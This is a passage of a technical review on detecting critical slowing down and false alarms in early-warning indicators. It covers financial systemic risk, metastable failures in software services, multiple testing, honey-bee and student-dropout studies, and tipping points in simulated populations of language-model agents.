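Infrequent trading can also create misleading autocorrelation. In Billio and colleagues' data, the average lag-1 autocorrelation of monthly returns was 0.14 for hedge funds and slightly negative for banks, broker-dealers and insurers. They attribute this to assets that rarely trade and to the smoothing of reported returns. If a fund values its holdings less often during a crisis, the autocorrelation of its returns may rise because the prices are out of date.

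### Nineteen measures and the economy

In *Systemic risk and the macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2016) tested whether 19 measures of systemic risk could help predict shocks to industrial production and other economic outcomes in the United States and Europe. They looked at the whole distribution of these shocks, not just the average. A measure can be useful if it shows that a severe downturn has become more likely, even when normal growth is still the most likely outcome.

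Individual measures were generally poor at predicting economic shocks, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Giglio and colleagues then combined the measures into indexes, which predicted shocks in data they had not used to build the indexes.

Combining measures can help, but it helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose that each of 19 measures has a correlation of 0.2 with the true level of stress. If their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.66 with the true level. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, that figure is only 0.27. Measures based on the same share prices probably share many of their errors, so adding more of them helps less than adding a different kind of data.

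These results support using a combined index to assess the risk of an economic downturn. They don't show that the financial system recovers more slowly from shocks before a crisis, because most such measures describe volatility, losses, credit conditions or links between institutions. A change in any of these can make a downturn more likely without changing the recovery rate.

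## How can heavier load be told apart from a real loss of recovery?

An analyst who has only a share price can't tell larger shocks from slower recovery. Operators of computer services have more information because they usually record incoming requests as well as the response. But three situations can still look alike on a dashboard. Traffic may have grown while recovery stays the same. The service may recover more slowly because it is running close to capacity. Or it may be close to a state in which overload sustains itself.

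### More traffic, same recovery

Suppose requests arrive independently, at an average of m per minute. If we divide the minute into n very short slots, each has probability m/n of containing one request, so its count has variance (m/n)(1 − m/n). These variances add up to m(1 − m/n), which tends to m as the slots get shorter, so the variance of the count per minute equals its mean. If traffic doubles from 100 to 200 requests a minute, the variance doubles too, but the lag-1 autocorrelation stays at zero because the number of requests in one minute doesn't affect the number in the next.

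Variance also rises with load in quantities that take time to recover. In the standard model of a service with ample capacity, the number of open sessions has a variance equal to its mean. If sessions last five minutes on average, the autocorrelation of that number over one minute is 0.82 at any level of traffic.

Real traffic is harder to interpret because its average rate changes. Suppose the rate swings smoothly between 50 and 150 requests a minute over a day. The counts per minute then have a variance of 1,350, of which 1,250 comes from the daily cycle. Their lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.93, even though nothing in the system needs to recover. If traffic doubles, the variance nearly quadruples and the autocorrelation rises to 0.96.

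Bursts have a similar effect. In the next example, the underlying rate varies by 10 percent around its mean, and its deviations have a correlation of 0.9 from one minute to the next:

| Mean requests per minute | Variance of the count | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 600 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 0.82 |

The bursts last equally long in every row. But their variance grows with the square of the traffic, while the variance from independent arrivals grows only in proportion to it, so the bursts make up a growing share of the total. A service that is only becoming more popular can therefore show both of the usual warning signals, rising variance and rising autocorrelation.

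### Slower recovery near capacity

The standard model of a busy service is a queue with one server, random arrivals and random service times. If the server can handle 100 requests a second, a request spends 1/(100 − load) seconds in the system on average. The queue's recovery time, which queueing theorists call the relaxation time, is 1/(√capacity − √load)². This gives:

| Requests per second | Mean number in the system | Variance of that number | Mean time in the system | Recovery time |
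|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 s | 0.12 s |
| 90 | 9 | 90 | 0.1 s | 3.8 s |
| 99 | 99 | 9,900 | 1 s | about 400 s |

Near capacity, the queue is longer and the server has less spare time to clear it. Halving the spare capacity therefore doubles the average delay but roughly quadruples the recovery time.

This slowing down is real, but it can be hard to see in ordinary monitoring data. With one reading of the queue per minute, the autocorrelation stays close to zero until the load reaches about 97 percent of capacity. At 99 percent, an hour of data is equivalent to only about nine independent measurements. The number of completed requests doesn't show the slowing, because in the steady state completions are as random as arrivals. Their variance therefore equals their mean and their autocorrelation is zero, even at 99 percent load.

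The slowing reverses when the load falls. If traffic drops from 99 to 90 requests a second, the server clears the extra backlog in about nine seconds and the recovery time returns to 3.8 seconds. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) point out that this kind of queue has no second state to get stuck in. Below capacity, even a very long queue empties in a time proportional to its length.

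### Overload that sustains itself

When a service is too slow, its clients give up waiting and resend their requests, which adds to the load and can create a second state. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for failures of this kind. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) explains that throughput recovers from ordinary overload once the shock is over, but stays low in a metastable failure.

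In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) identified 21 metastable failures from hundreds of public incident reports, although some reports were too vague for them to be sure. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace metastable failures to components that would each settle if left alone but keep disturbing one another. They also warn that the symptoms vary. For example, when one large gaming platform failed this way, the number of active servers oscillated.

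If calls arrive at 60 percent of capacity and each is tried up to four times, retries can raise the load to 240 percent of capacity. The same demand can therefore lead to nearly every call succeeding on its first attempt or to nearly every attempt timing out. Huang and colleagues show that a service is safe from any temporary trigger if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the load can be amplified. With four attempts per call, that limit is 25 percent of capacity, and few operators would want to leave the other 75 percent idle.

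A service can be vulnerable long before its recovery slows. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server stayed overloaded if its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered if the limit was 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so its requests time out, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds.

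The standard queue formulas put the chance of 35 or more requests in the system during normal operation at less than one in ten billion, and timeouts are about as rare. The two versions therefore have practically the same variance, autocorrelation and recovery time, and no analysis of their everyday fluctuations could show which one is in danger. The danger is a shock large enough to push the system across the boundary of its basin, and the recovery rate does not measure how far away that boundary is.

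The feedback can affect everyday fluctuations only if some requests time out even without a surge. In an example from Alvaro and colleagues, a server with the same capacity receives 9.5 requests a second and clients wait nine seconds, so about 1 percent of requests would time out even if nobody retried. An operator might see slowing down, but it would be hard to distinguish from the slowing of any queue at 95 percent of capacity.

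### Which measurements showed the feedback

Huang and colleagues describe a load test at Twitter that pushed a service into a metastable failure. Operators reduced the load in steps until it was more than 20 percent lower than shortly before the peak, but the queue was over 50 percent longer and the success rate was still falling. Operators could not have seen this from the load alone. The program was also spending more time on garbage collection, which clears unused data from memory. Waiting requests fill the memory, clearing it uses processor time, and the slower processing lengthens the queue. The service recovered only after a restart.

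Their experiment with a database showed the effect of retries. The database handled about 6,200 requests a second, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries. After the researchers cut the main server's processing power by 80 percent for ten seconds, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second and successful requests fell to about 600 and stayed there. Latency levelled off at about three seconds because clients gave up at that point, so it was a poor measure of the overload's severity.

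In another of their experiments, the informative measurement was the hit rate of a cache, which is a fast store of recent answers. The hit rate is the share of requests the cache can serve. After the cache lost its most popular entries, the database behind it became too slow to refill it, so the hit rate stayed low and errors stayed high.

### Comparing periods with the same load

An operator can rule out heavier traffic as the cause of slower recovery by comparing periods with the same load. Suppose new software lowers the capacity of the queue in the table from 100 to 95 requests a second. At a load of 90 requests a second, the recovery time rises from 3.8 to 14.8 seconds, while the average time in the system only doubles.

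The comparison can't distinguish a loss of capacity from feedback. The requests must also be of the same kind, since longer requests are a heavier load even if their number is the same. The comparison can't be made at all if traffic has only ever grown. Huang and colleagues made it on three normal days at Twitter and found that queue length and garbage collection were correlated even at similar loads. Because correlation doesn't prove causation, they also reproduced the feedback in a small program.

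After a surge, a service may perform worse than before at the same load simply because it still has a backlog. Zhang and Wang tested this in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) on vLLM, a program that runs language models. Calls normally arrived at 60 percent of capacity but rose to 270 percent for 107 seconds. This left a backlog that would take 182 seconds to clear at full capacity. Once calls returned to normal, only 40 percent of capacity was free, so clearing it should take about 455 seconds.

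Without retries, service recovered 480 to 540 seconds after the surge, close to the calculated clearing time. With up to three retries, clients received none of the responses to calls that arrived in the next 12 minutes. Cancelling abandoned attempts raised the share of responses delivered to between 13 and 38 percent across three models, but service did not recover in any run. In this system, poor service was therefore evidence of a self-sustaining state when it lasted well beyond the calculated clearing time, but not when it lasted only eight minutes.

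### Removing the effect of the input

If no two periods match, an analyst can model how the input affects a measurement and then look for slowing down in the residual, the part that the model doesn't explain. For the daily cycle above, the analyst subtracts the expected count for each minute from the observed count and divides the difference by the square root of the expected count. The result has a variance of 1 and no autocorrelation at any level of traffic.

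A queue is harder to correct for load. Its mean length rises from 9 to 99 as the load goes from 90 to 99, so a straight line fits the mean badly. Even after subtracting the exact mean, the variance is 90 at the lower load and 9,900 at the higher one. The analyst must therefore compare each residual with the normal fluctuations at that load.

The input must also be the number of original requests, not the number of attempts. If Zhang and Wang had used attempts, their engine would have looked like an ordinary one receiving more load than it could handle, even though the engine's failure was producing most of that load.

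This method can rule out only the influences that the analyst has included in the model. Slowing in the residual may still come from something unrecorded, such as longer requests. A very flexible model can also fit real slowing and so remove it from the residual.

### Allowing for input with a memory

Some of the input usually remains unexplained, and it may be correlated over time. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the autocorrelation of a variable with recovery rate k when the correlations in the noise fade at a rate β:

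autocorrelation over time t = (k exp(−βt) − β exp(−kt))/(k − β)

With k = 1, the autocorrelation over one time unit is 0.41 if β is 10 and 0.93 if β is 0.2. Applying the usual one-variable formula to 0.93 would give a recovery rate of 0.07, fourteen times slower than the true rate of 1, although only the noise has changed.

Checking the autocorrelation at a longer delay can reveal the error. If there were only one rate, the autocorrelation over two time units would be 0.93², or 0.87, but the formula gives 0.80. Fitting the formula to several delays can recover both rates if there is enough data. However, the formula gives the same result if k and β are swapped, so the fit can't show which rate belongs to the system. A separate record of the input can identify β, because the input's own autocorrelation depends on that rate alone.

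With such a record, the analyst can rule out more persistent input as the cause of rising autocorrelation. But the estimate of k still doesn't show whether recovery changed because of load, lost capacity or feedback.

### Goodput against offered load

Goodput is the useful work that a service completes, and offered load is the work that its clients originally request. In a healthy service, the two are nearly equal. In ordinary overload, goodput levels off near capacity, then follows the load down once any backlog is cleared. In a metastable failure, goodput stays low even at a load that the service used to handle, as in the database experiment.

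A plot of goodput against offered load can therefore distinguish a busy service from a stuck one. It can't give an early warning, because goodput keeps up with the load before the trigger, however vulnerable the service is. In a simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a surge that the service barely survived even raised goodput briefly.

The operator also needs a count that separates useful work from wasted work. When Zhang and Wang cancelled abandoned attempts, the engine spent 79 to 85 percent of its prompt processing on attempts that it later aborted. Its built-in counter missed a third to half of the prompt text it processed, because it records a prompt only when the first piece of the answer appears. A low reading could therefore mean that the engine was idle or that it was busy with work nobody would receive. Counting the complete answers that reach clients avoids this problem, but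 the operator still has to decide how late an answer can arrive and still be useful.

### Small deliberate disturbances

An operator can also measure recovery directly by adding a known batch of requests and timing how long the queue takes to return to normal. When 90 requests arrive each second, the queue in the table clears 50 extra requests in about five seconds. If its capacity has dropped to 95 requests a second, clearing them takes about ten seconds.

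When an operator disturbs the system deliberately and chooses the size and timing, stronger or more persistent natural noise can't explain a slower average return. This test also works if natural noise never pushes the system in the direction where it recovers slowly. The last part of the return is the most informative, because one-way interactions can make a disturbance grow at first even when the system is far from a tipping point.

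Near capacity, the test has to be repeated many times. At 99 requests a second, the standard deviation of the queue is about 100, so an extra 50 requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Measuring their initial effect to within 20 percent would take about 100 repetitions. If the repetitions are one recovery time apart, the experiment lasts 11 hours, and the load must stay the same throughout.

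Comparing recovery times after disturbances of different sizes can reveal feedback. Without retries, the time to clear a long queue is proportional to its length. In Alvaro and colleagues' model with retries, the recovery time from a full queue rose sharply once the queue could hold more than about 75 requests. A recovery time that grows faster than the size of the disturbance suggests that the service is adding to its own load.

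Testing with small disturbances can't rule out a metastable failure. In the example from Isaacs and colleagues, 20 extra requests would clear in about four seconds whether the queue could hold 35 requests or 150. An operator can find the boundary only by using a disturbance large enough to risk crossing it, as in the load test at Twitter.

Isaacs and colleagues therefore look for dangerous settings in mathematical models and simulations first, then reproduce the failure in an emulator, and only then run a stress test on the real service. Passing such a test gives limited reassurance, because a slightly larger disruption can still prevent recovery. The database that Huang and colleagues tested recovered from an 80 percent cut in processing power that lasted nine seconds, but not from one that lasted ten.

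## How many false alarms come from screening many indicators?

An operator who follows 40 metrics and computes variance, autocorrelation and skewness for each runs 120 tests for a rising trend. If the system is stable and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the operator should expect six false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8 percent. If the tests are correlated, the average is still six, but the false alarms cluster, so some rounds of screening produce none and others produce dozens.

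Repeating the screen produces more false alarms. If each test uses the last 30 days of data, a year contains about twelve separate windows, so even a single indicator has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm over the year. Checking daily raises that chance further, because an indicator can cross its threshold between monthly checks.

### Why a single p-value is already wrong

These figures assume that each test really has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but the usual test for a trend has a much higher one. For n independent values in random order, Kendall's tau has a mean of zero and a variance of

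2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))

The standard procedure in the first section gave a curve of about 485 values. For that length, the formula gives tau a standard deviation of 0.03, so a tau of only 0.06 would pass as significant.

Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the values on the curve are not independent. Each time the window moves, it gains one measurement and loses another. If the window is half as long as the record, no measurement is both gained and lost, so the changes are nearly independent and the variance behaves like a random walk. For a random walk, tau has a standard deviation of 0.49, however long the record. Almost any rise would therefore appear significant in a test that assumes independence.

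*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a stable simulated population whose autocorrelation rose by chance, with a Kendall's tau of 0.7. How often a given tau occurs by chance also depends on the window length. *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* (Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu, 2022) reports 400 simulated records of the harvested population under constant conditions. Lengthening the window from 5 percent of the record to half of it raised the share of records that exceeded a fixed tau threshold from 10 to 40 percent.

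They recommend a modified test that widens the expected spread of tau according to the autocorrelation of the indicator's ranks. It needs only one record and no simulations, and it worked well with strongly overlapping windows that each covered a tenth of the record. Robinson and Donovan (2025) also use it in *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems*. The test estimates the autocorrelation from the indicator curve itself, so it is probably less reliable with very long windows.

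### Comparing the record with artificial ones

The more common remedy is to generate surrogates, artificial series that resemble the record but come from a process that does not change. *Observed trends in the magnitude and persistence of monthly temperature variability* uses 1,000 surrogates with the same Fourier spectrum as the original. The usual way to make and use them is as follows:

1. Detrend the record and split it into waves of different frequencies.
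2. Keep the strength of each wave, but shift it by a random amount. Add the waves up again to get a series with the same variance and autocorrelation as the record but no systematic change over time.
3. Compute the indicator and its tau with exactly the same filter and window as for the real record.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of surrogates with a tau at least as large as the real one.

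Surrogates made this way lose any bursts or skewness in the original, so they suit tests of variance and autocorrelation better than tests of skewness. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* uses a simpler method, drawing the detrended values at random. This removes the system's memory, so it is safe only if that memory is short compared with the window.

An analyst can instead simulate from a fitted model of a stable system, as Dakos and colleagues did in the first section. Boettiger and Hastings also fit a second model, in which the condition moves steadily towards a fold, and simulate 500 series from each. This gives the rate of missed transitions as well as the rate of false alarms. With the threshold set so that 5 percent of the stable series raised an alarm, they detected these proportions of the series heading for a transition:

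| Data to which they fitted the models | Measurements | Detected from the trend in variance | Detected by comparing the fit of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in an experiment | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, the trend in variance was no better than chance. The last column overstates the method's performance, because the test series came from the same two models that the method compares. The calculation still shows whether a record is long enough to be worth testing.

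### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 120 tests, each p-value must be at most 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole screen at or below 5 percent. A thousand surrogates cannot give a p-value smaller than about 0.001, so the analyst needs at least 2,399.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false, so a few false alarms are acceptable if there are many true ones. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the p-values of the 120 tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one below 0.05 times its rank divided by 120. That test and all those before it count as alarms. This keeps the expected proportion of alarms that are false to at most 5% when the tests are independent or have some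 kinds of positive correlation.

Bonferroni is too strict when the tests are strongly correlated, as they are when many metrics respond to the same traffic. A joint test allows for this by resampling all the series together. To create each artificial dataset, the analyst picks a random shift for each frequency and applies it to the waves of all 40 series, which preserves the correlations between them. The analyst then runs all 120 tests on each artificial dataset and records the smallest p-value. The real screen raises an alarm only if its smallest p-value is lower than the smallest p-value in 95 percent of the artificial datasets.

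To see what these corrections cost, suppose that a metric carries a real signal, strong enough for a single test at the 5 percent level to detect it 80 percent of the time. With normally distributed test statistics, the chance of detecting it becomes:

| Procedure | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| One test, named beforehand | 80% |
| Bonferroni, 5 tests | 56% |
| Bonferroni, 120 tests | 20% |
| Joint test, 120 tests with correlations of 0.5 | 27% |
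| Joint test, 120 tests with correlations of 0.9 | 54% |
| False discovery rate, one signal among 120 tests | about 20% |
| False discovery rate, 30 equally strong signals among 120 tests | about 50% |

Another option is to choose the indicator on one episode and test it on another. If both episodes carry this signal and the tests are independent, the right indicator ranks first in the first episode a little less than half the time. It then passes a single test in the second 80 percent of the time, for an overall chance of about 38 percent. Pooling both episodes and applying Bonferroni would raise that to 57 percent. But testing on a fresh episode also protects against uncounted searches, such as trying several filters and keeping the best. The mouse study of metabolic syndrome had this problem because its gene group was chosen and tested on the same animals.

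None of these corrections removes a trend that is real but harmless, and more data would only make such a trend more statistically significant. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) reports that whole classes of systems always show early warning signals although they have no critical transitions.

### Choosing cases because they collapsed

Researchers often test early warning signals on records that end in a collapse, and this selection can create false evidence even when every p-value is correct. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares the problem to a Californian trial in which an expert put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The lower court convicted a man who matched. The state's supreme court reversed the decision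 because several people in a city of millions might match, so a small chance that an innocent person matches doesn't mean that someone who matches is probably guilty.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept all conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but in 266 simulations it died out by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation rose more often than in simulations not selected for collapse, and many of the values of Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently an indicator rises, were significantly higher.

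A population that crosses the threshold by chance must make a rapid run of steps in the same direction. The run looks like high autocorrelation, and the distance covered increases the variance in the last windows. The resulting alarm is misleading even though the populations did collapse, because a population in the same position at the time of the alarm was still more likely to recover than to die out. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up to this work, found that any unusually large fluctuation can mislead in the same way, whether or not a collapse follows.

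An analyst could avoid the bias by ending the record before the final run begins, but that requires knowing where the resting state is, and it moves near a real tipping point. Fitting a model of an approaching fold did better. It found no sign of a fold approaching in any of the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings warn that this method isn't immune to the bias either. Experiments with replicates avoid the problem because the researchers analyse every replicate, including those that don't collapse.

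### How often is an alarm true?

Even an unbiased test gives mostly false alarms if transitions are rare. Suppose a transition follows one in every 100 periods, and a test detects 80 percent of transitions with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. In 1,000 periods, the test catches 8 of the 10 transitions. The other 990 periods produce about 50 false alarms, so only 14 percent of alarms are true. If the test detects only 25 percent of transitions, as variance did in the simulated population above, 5 percent of alarms are true.

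A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more transitions. At a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the same test detects only 46 percent of transitions, and about half of its alarms are true. The better threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed transitions do. An alarm that is right one time in seven may be worth having if the response is an extra inspection, but probably not if it is a shutdown. Boettiger and Hastings object to fixing the false alarm rate at 5 percent by habit, because this treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe.

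### Honey-bee colonies

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested the usual indicators on both surviving and collapsing colonies. They used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes by sensors in ten hives in northern Italy from August to November 2018. Beekeepers treated five of the hives against the *Varroa* mite, and all five colonies survived. They left the other five hives, in a separate apiary four kilometres away, untreated, and four of those colonies collapsed.

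The researchers computed each indicator using only the data available up to that time, as a beekeeper would have to. They then scored how well its trend separated the two outcomes, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect:

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
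| Daily minimum | not tested | 0.48 |
| Slope of the spectrum | not tested | 0.50 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in colonies that survived. Falling mean temperature scored best, but with so few hives, each score has a standard error of about 0.2. The best of eight useless indicators would often score as high as 0.66.

The error rates are even less encouraging. Proverbio and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold for mean temperature using these same hives, which should have favoured the indicator. With readings every 20 minutes, the alarm went off in all five untreated hives and all five treated ones, with median dates of 20 September and 23 September respectively. With daily averages, it went off in three untreated hives and all five treated ones.

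This is convincing evidence against using these alarms in these hives, but ten hives are too few to rule out a modest signal. Hive temperature may also be a poor variable to monitor, since it sometimes stayed level while the number of bees fell. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in a simulation of the number of bees itself, variance and autocorrelation became significant only with about 1,600 days of data, much more than a season provides.

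### Students who stopped practising

Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion from a much larger dataset, 1.67 million attempts at mathematics problems by 9,401 students on a learning platform. They counted a warning when an indicator was more than two standard deviations from its running average at two or more successive points. By this rule, 88.2 percent of the students showed a warning before they dropped out.

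Saqr and colleagues studied 9,401 students, all of whom dropped out. They did not test students who stayed, so nobody knows how many of those students would also have shown a warning. They discuss possible false positives among the 14.5 percent of students whose warnings all came in the first half of their record, and describe these students as not dropping out afterwards. But this group can't serve as a comparison, because the dataset contains only dropouts.

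The figure is also high in large part because the study counted a student as detected if any of six indicators gave a warning. No single indicator did so for more than 51.7 percent of students. Two of the six are the same measurement, since the return rate is defined as 1 minus the autocorrelation. If the five distinct indicators were independent, a false alarm rate of 35 percent for each would flag 88 percent of stable students. That rate is plausible for a rule that checks a slowly wandering curve more than 100 times per student, and the study did not use surrogate data or a null model that could rule it out.

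Saqr and colleagues point out that warnings were concentrated late in the record, with only 0.1 percent in the first quarter, but warnings were hardly possible that early because the indicators needed 50 problems before they could start and the average student solved 178. The last quarter had slightly fewer warnings than the third (37.9 against 39.7 percent), although slowing down should be strongest at the end.

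The 88.2 percent is the share of dropouts who showed a warning, but a teacher needs to know what share of students with a warning will drop out. If one student in ten drops out and 10 percent of those who stay also show a warning, about half the warnings are true. If 80 percent of those who stay show one, only 11 percent are true, and a teacher learns almost nothing from a warning. Running the same analysis on students who completed their practice would show which case is closer to the truth.

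### A defensible protocol

O'Brien and colleagues set a better example with their lake plankton, where most of the series did not lead to a transition. An operator who wants to use early warning signals could combine such controls with a short list of tests:

1. Name the transition to be detected and the feedback that would cause it.
2. Choose one or two observables that should have a large loading on the slow direction, and one or two indicators for each. Write down the reason for each choice, the expected direction of change, the window and the filter before looking at the data.
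3. Simulate a stable system and one approaching the transition, with records as long and as noisy as the real ones. If the test detects few transitions at an acceptable false alarm rate, collect more data or measure recovery directly.
4. Set the threshold for the whole monitoring period. If the operator will check four indicators every day for a year, run the same daily checks on simulated stable years and choose a threshold that only 5 percent of those years ever cross.
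5. Test the rule without changes on new episodes, including periods that resemble the dangerous ones but ended without a transition. Report every alarm and every miss.

The other metrics can stay on the dashboard, and a trend in one of them may be worth investigating. That metric should be used as an alarm only after it has passed the same test on later data.

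## Which metrics of AI agent ecosystems would plausibly show slowing down?

An AI agent ecosystem is a large population of AI agents that interact with one another and with shared services, for example by messaging or trading. Its operators can log almost everything, from message counts to the agents' stated opinions, so they have far more variables to choose from than an ecologist does, but much less evidence about which to choose. Several research groups have made populations of language-model agents tip from one state to another, but only in simulations. There appears to be no validated early warning indicator for deployed ecosystems yet.

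### A community that can starve

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Human Values Matter*. They built a community of 25 agents, all running on the language model GPT-4o. Each simulated day, every agent picks one of three factories to work in and shares its output with the other workers there. An agent that can't consume about one unit of resources a day drops out of the population. Agents can also send messages, give each other resources, attack each other and enlarge the population. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove human values, such as benevolence, and tracked the number of agents.

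To find the tipping point, they started runs with between 3 and 33 agents and estimated the average daily change at each population size. The change is zero at a high, stable population and at a lower, unstable one, which corresponds to the edge state. The distance between the two is the width of the basin. They then computed the lag-1 autocorrelation of the population's deviations from its mean, using only runs that did not collapse. In each altered condition, about half the agents had lost the value in question:

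| Value removed | Basin width (agents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 |

(The last column applies the one-variable formula from the first section.)

Autocorrelation is higher in narrower basins, as theory predicts. Four values would fall in this order by chance only one time in 24. However, the basin widths and the autocorrelations come from the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence. The difference between 0.985 and 0.989 is also within sampling error. With the 5,320 pairs of successive days that Zhang and colleagues used per condition, its standard error would be about 0.003 even if every pair were independent.

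The sizes of the changes fit the fold equation less well than their order does. In that equation, the recovery rate is proportional to the distance between the stable state and the edge state. Removing tradition widened the basin by 13 percent but nearly tripled the implied recovery rate.

Growth may explain part of this, because a trend alone raises autocorrelation. Without tradition, the surviving populations reached their resting level sooner, so their data probably included less growth. The autocorrelation at longer delays also doesn't fit a single recovery rate. With a single rate, a value of 0.958 after one day would fall to 0.68 after nine days, but the measured value turned negative after eight to ten days.

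The comparison still has some value because growth towards a resting level is a recovery, though from a large disturbance rather than a small one.

A bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues compared separate communities with fixed values, so no community moved towards a tipping point while they tracked its autocorrelation. In another experiment, they varied the share of agents without benevolence, and the average population changed abruptly at about 25 percent. The autocorrelations they report are for 50 percent, which is beyond that point. Measurements at 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent would have tested whether a warning comes before the change. They also tested only population size for slowing down.

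### What slowed in experiments on agreement

In other experiments, agents have to agree on an opinion or a word. These experiments give some idea of which quantity slows down, and it isn't always the same one.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions, counted as +1 and −1. One agent at a time saw everyone's opinions and chose again. If m is the average opinion, most models chose the first opinion with a probability close to

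½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. For most models it falls as the group grows. If we count time in updates per agent, the average opinion in a large group follows dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m, which gives these recovery times:

| β | Stable average opinion | Recovery time (updates per agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.96 | 1.2 |
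| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The average opinion therefore slows down near β = 1. A single agent's opinion would be a poor substitute because, below β = 1, its variance is always 1, while the variance of the average grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β). But agreement fades smoothly as β falls to 1, so slowing down here would not warn of a sudden collapse.

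De Marzo and colleagues measured something else, the time a group takes to become unanimous. It rose steeply near a critical group size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. (For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the critical size was above 1,000, so newer models may rarely reach this limit.)

The time to unanimity can rise as if the group were critically slowing down, but mostly because the group has to wait for a moment when no agent happens to dissent. Even when everyone agrees, each agent dissents at its next update with a probability of about exp(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N exp(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number reaches 1 when β = ln(N)/2, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues use to find the critical size. For 30 agents, the threshold is 1.7, and at that value the average opinion recovers within about 1.4 updates per agent. An operator who recorded only the time to unanimity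 would therefore see a large slowdown in a population that still recovers quickly.

The 2026 reanalysis *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* traces the critical size to another cause, concluding that β falls because models misjudge the majority when they read a long list of opinions. If so, giving the agents a count instead of a list might remove the limit. However, convergence time isn't always misleading. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (2025) found that it peaks at the transition to consensus in a classical opinion model without language models, as critical slowing down would predict.

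In a third experiment, the spread of opinions slowed down. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, let 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin over 80 rounds. Each agent saw only its neighbours' messages and had instructions on how much weight to give them. The standard deviation of the agents' opinions halved in about

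ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|)

rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights. This is 3.1 rounds if λ₂ is 0.8 and 13.5 rounds if it is 0.95.

λ₂ is close to 1 when, for example, two groups hardly listen to each other. The slow direction is then the difference between the groups, and the average opinion of two equal groups has no loading on it. An operator who logged only the average would miss the slowing, while one who logged only the spread could miss the kind that occurs near β = 1. The experiments by Yazici and colleagues did not involve a tipping point, but they measured the return to agreement directly, which avoids the problems of inferring it from fluctuations.

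The network's structure predicted how quickly the agents agreed but not what they agreed on, which depended mainly on the topic. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) similarly reports that connectivity did not explain the outcome in populations of up to 10,000 agents.

### A recovery rate computed from the models themselves

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, calculated the dominant eigenvalue for populations that settle on a shared word. In the game they studied, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. The researchers extracted the probability that a model picks each word given every possible memory. They used these probabilities to write equations for a very large population, then derived the Jacobian of those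 equations at full consensus.

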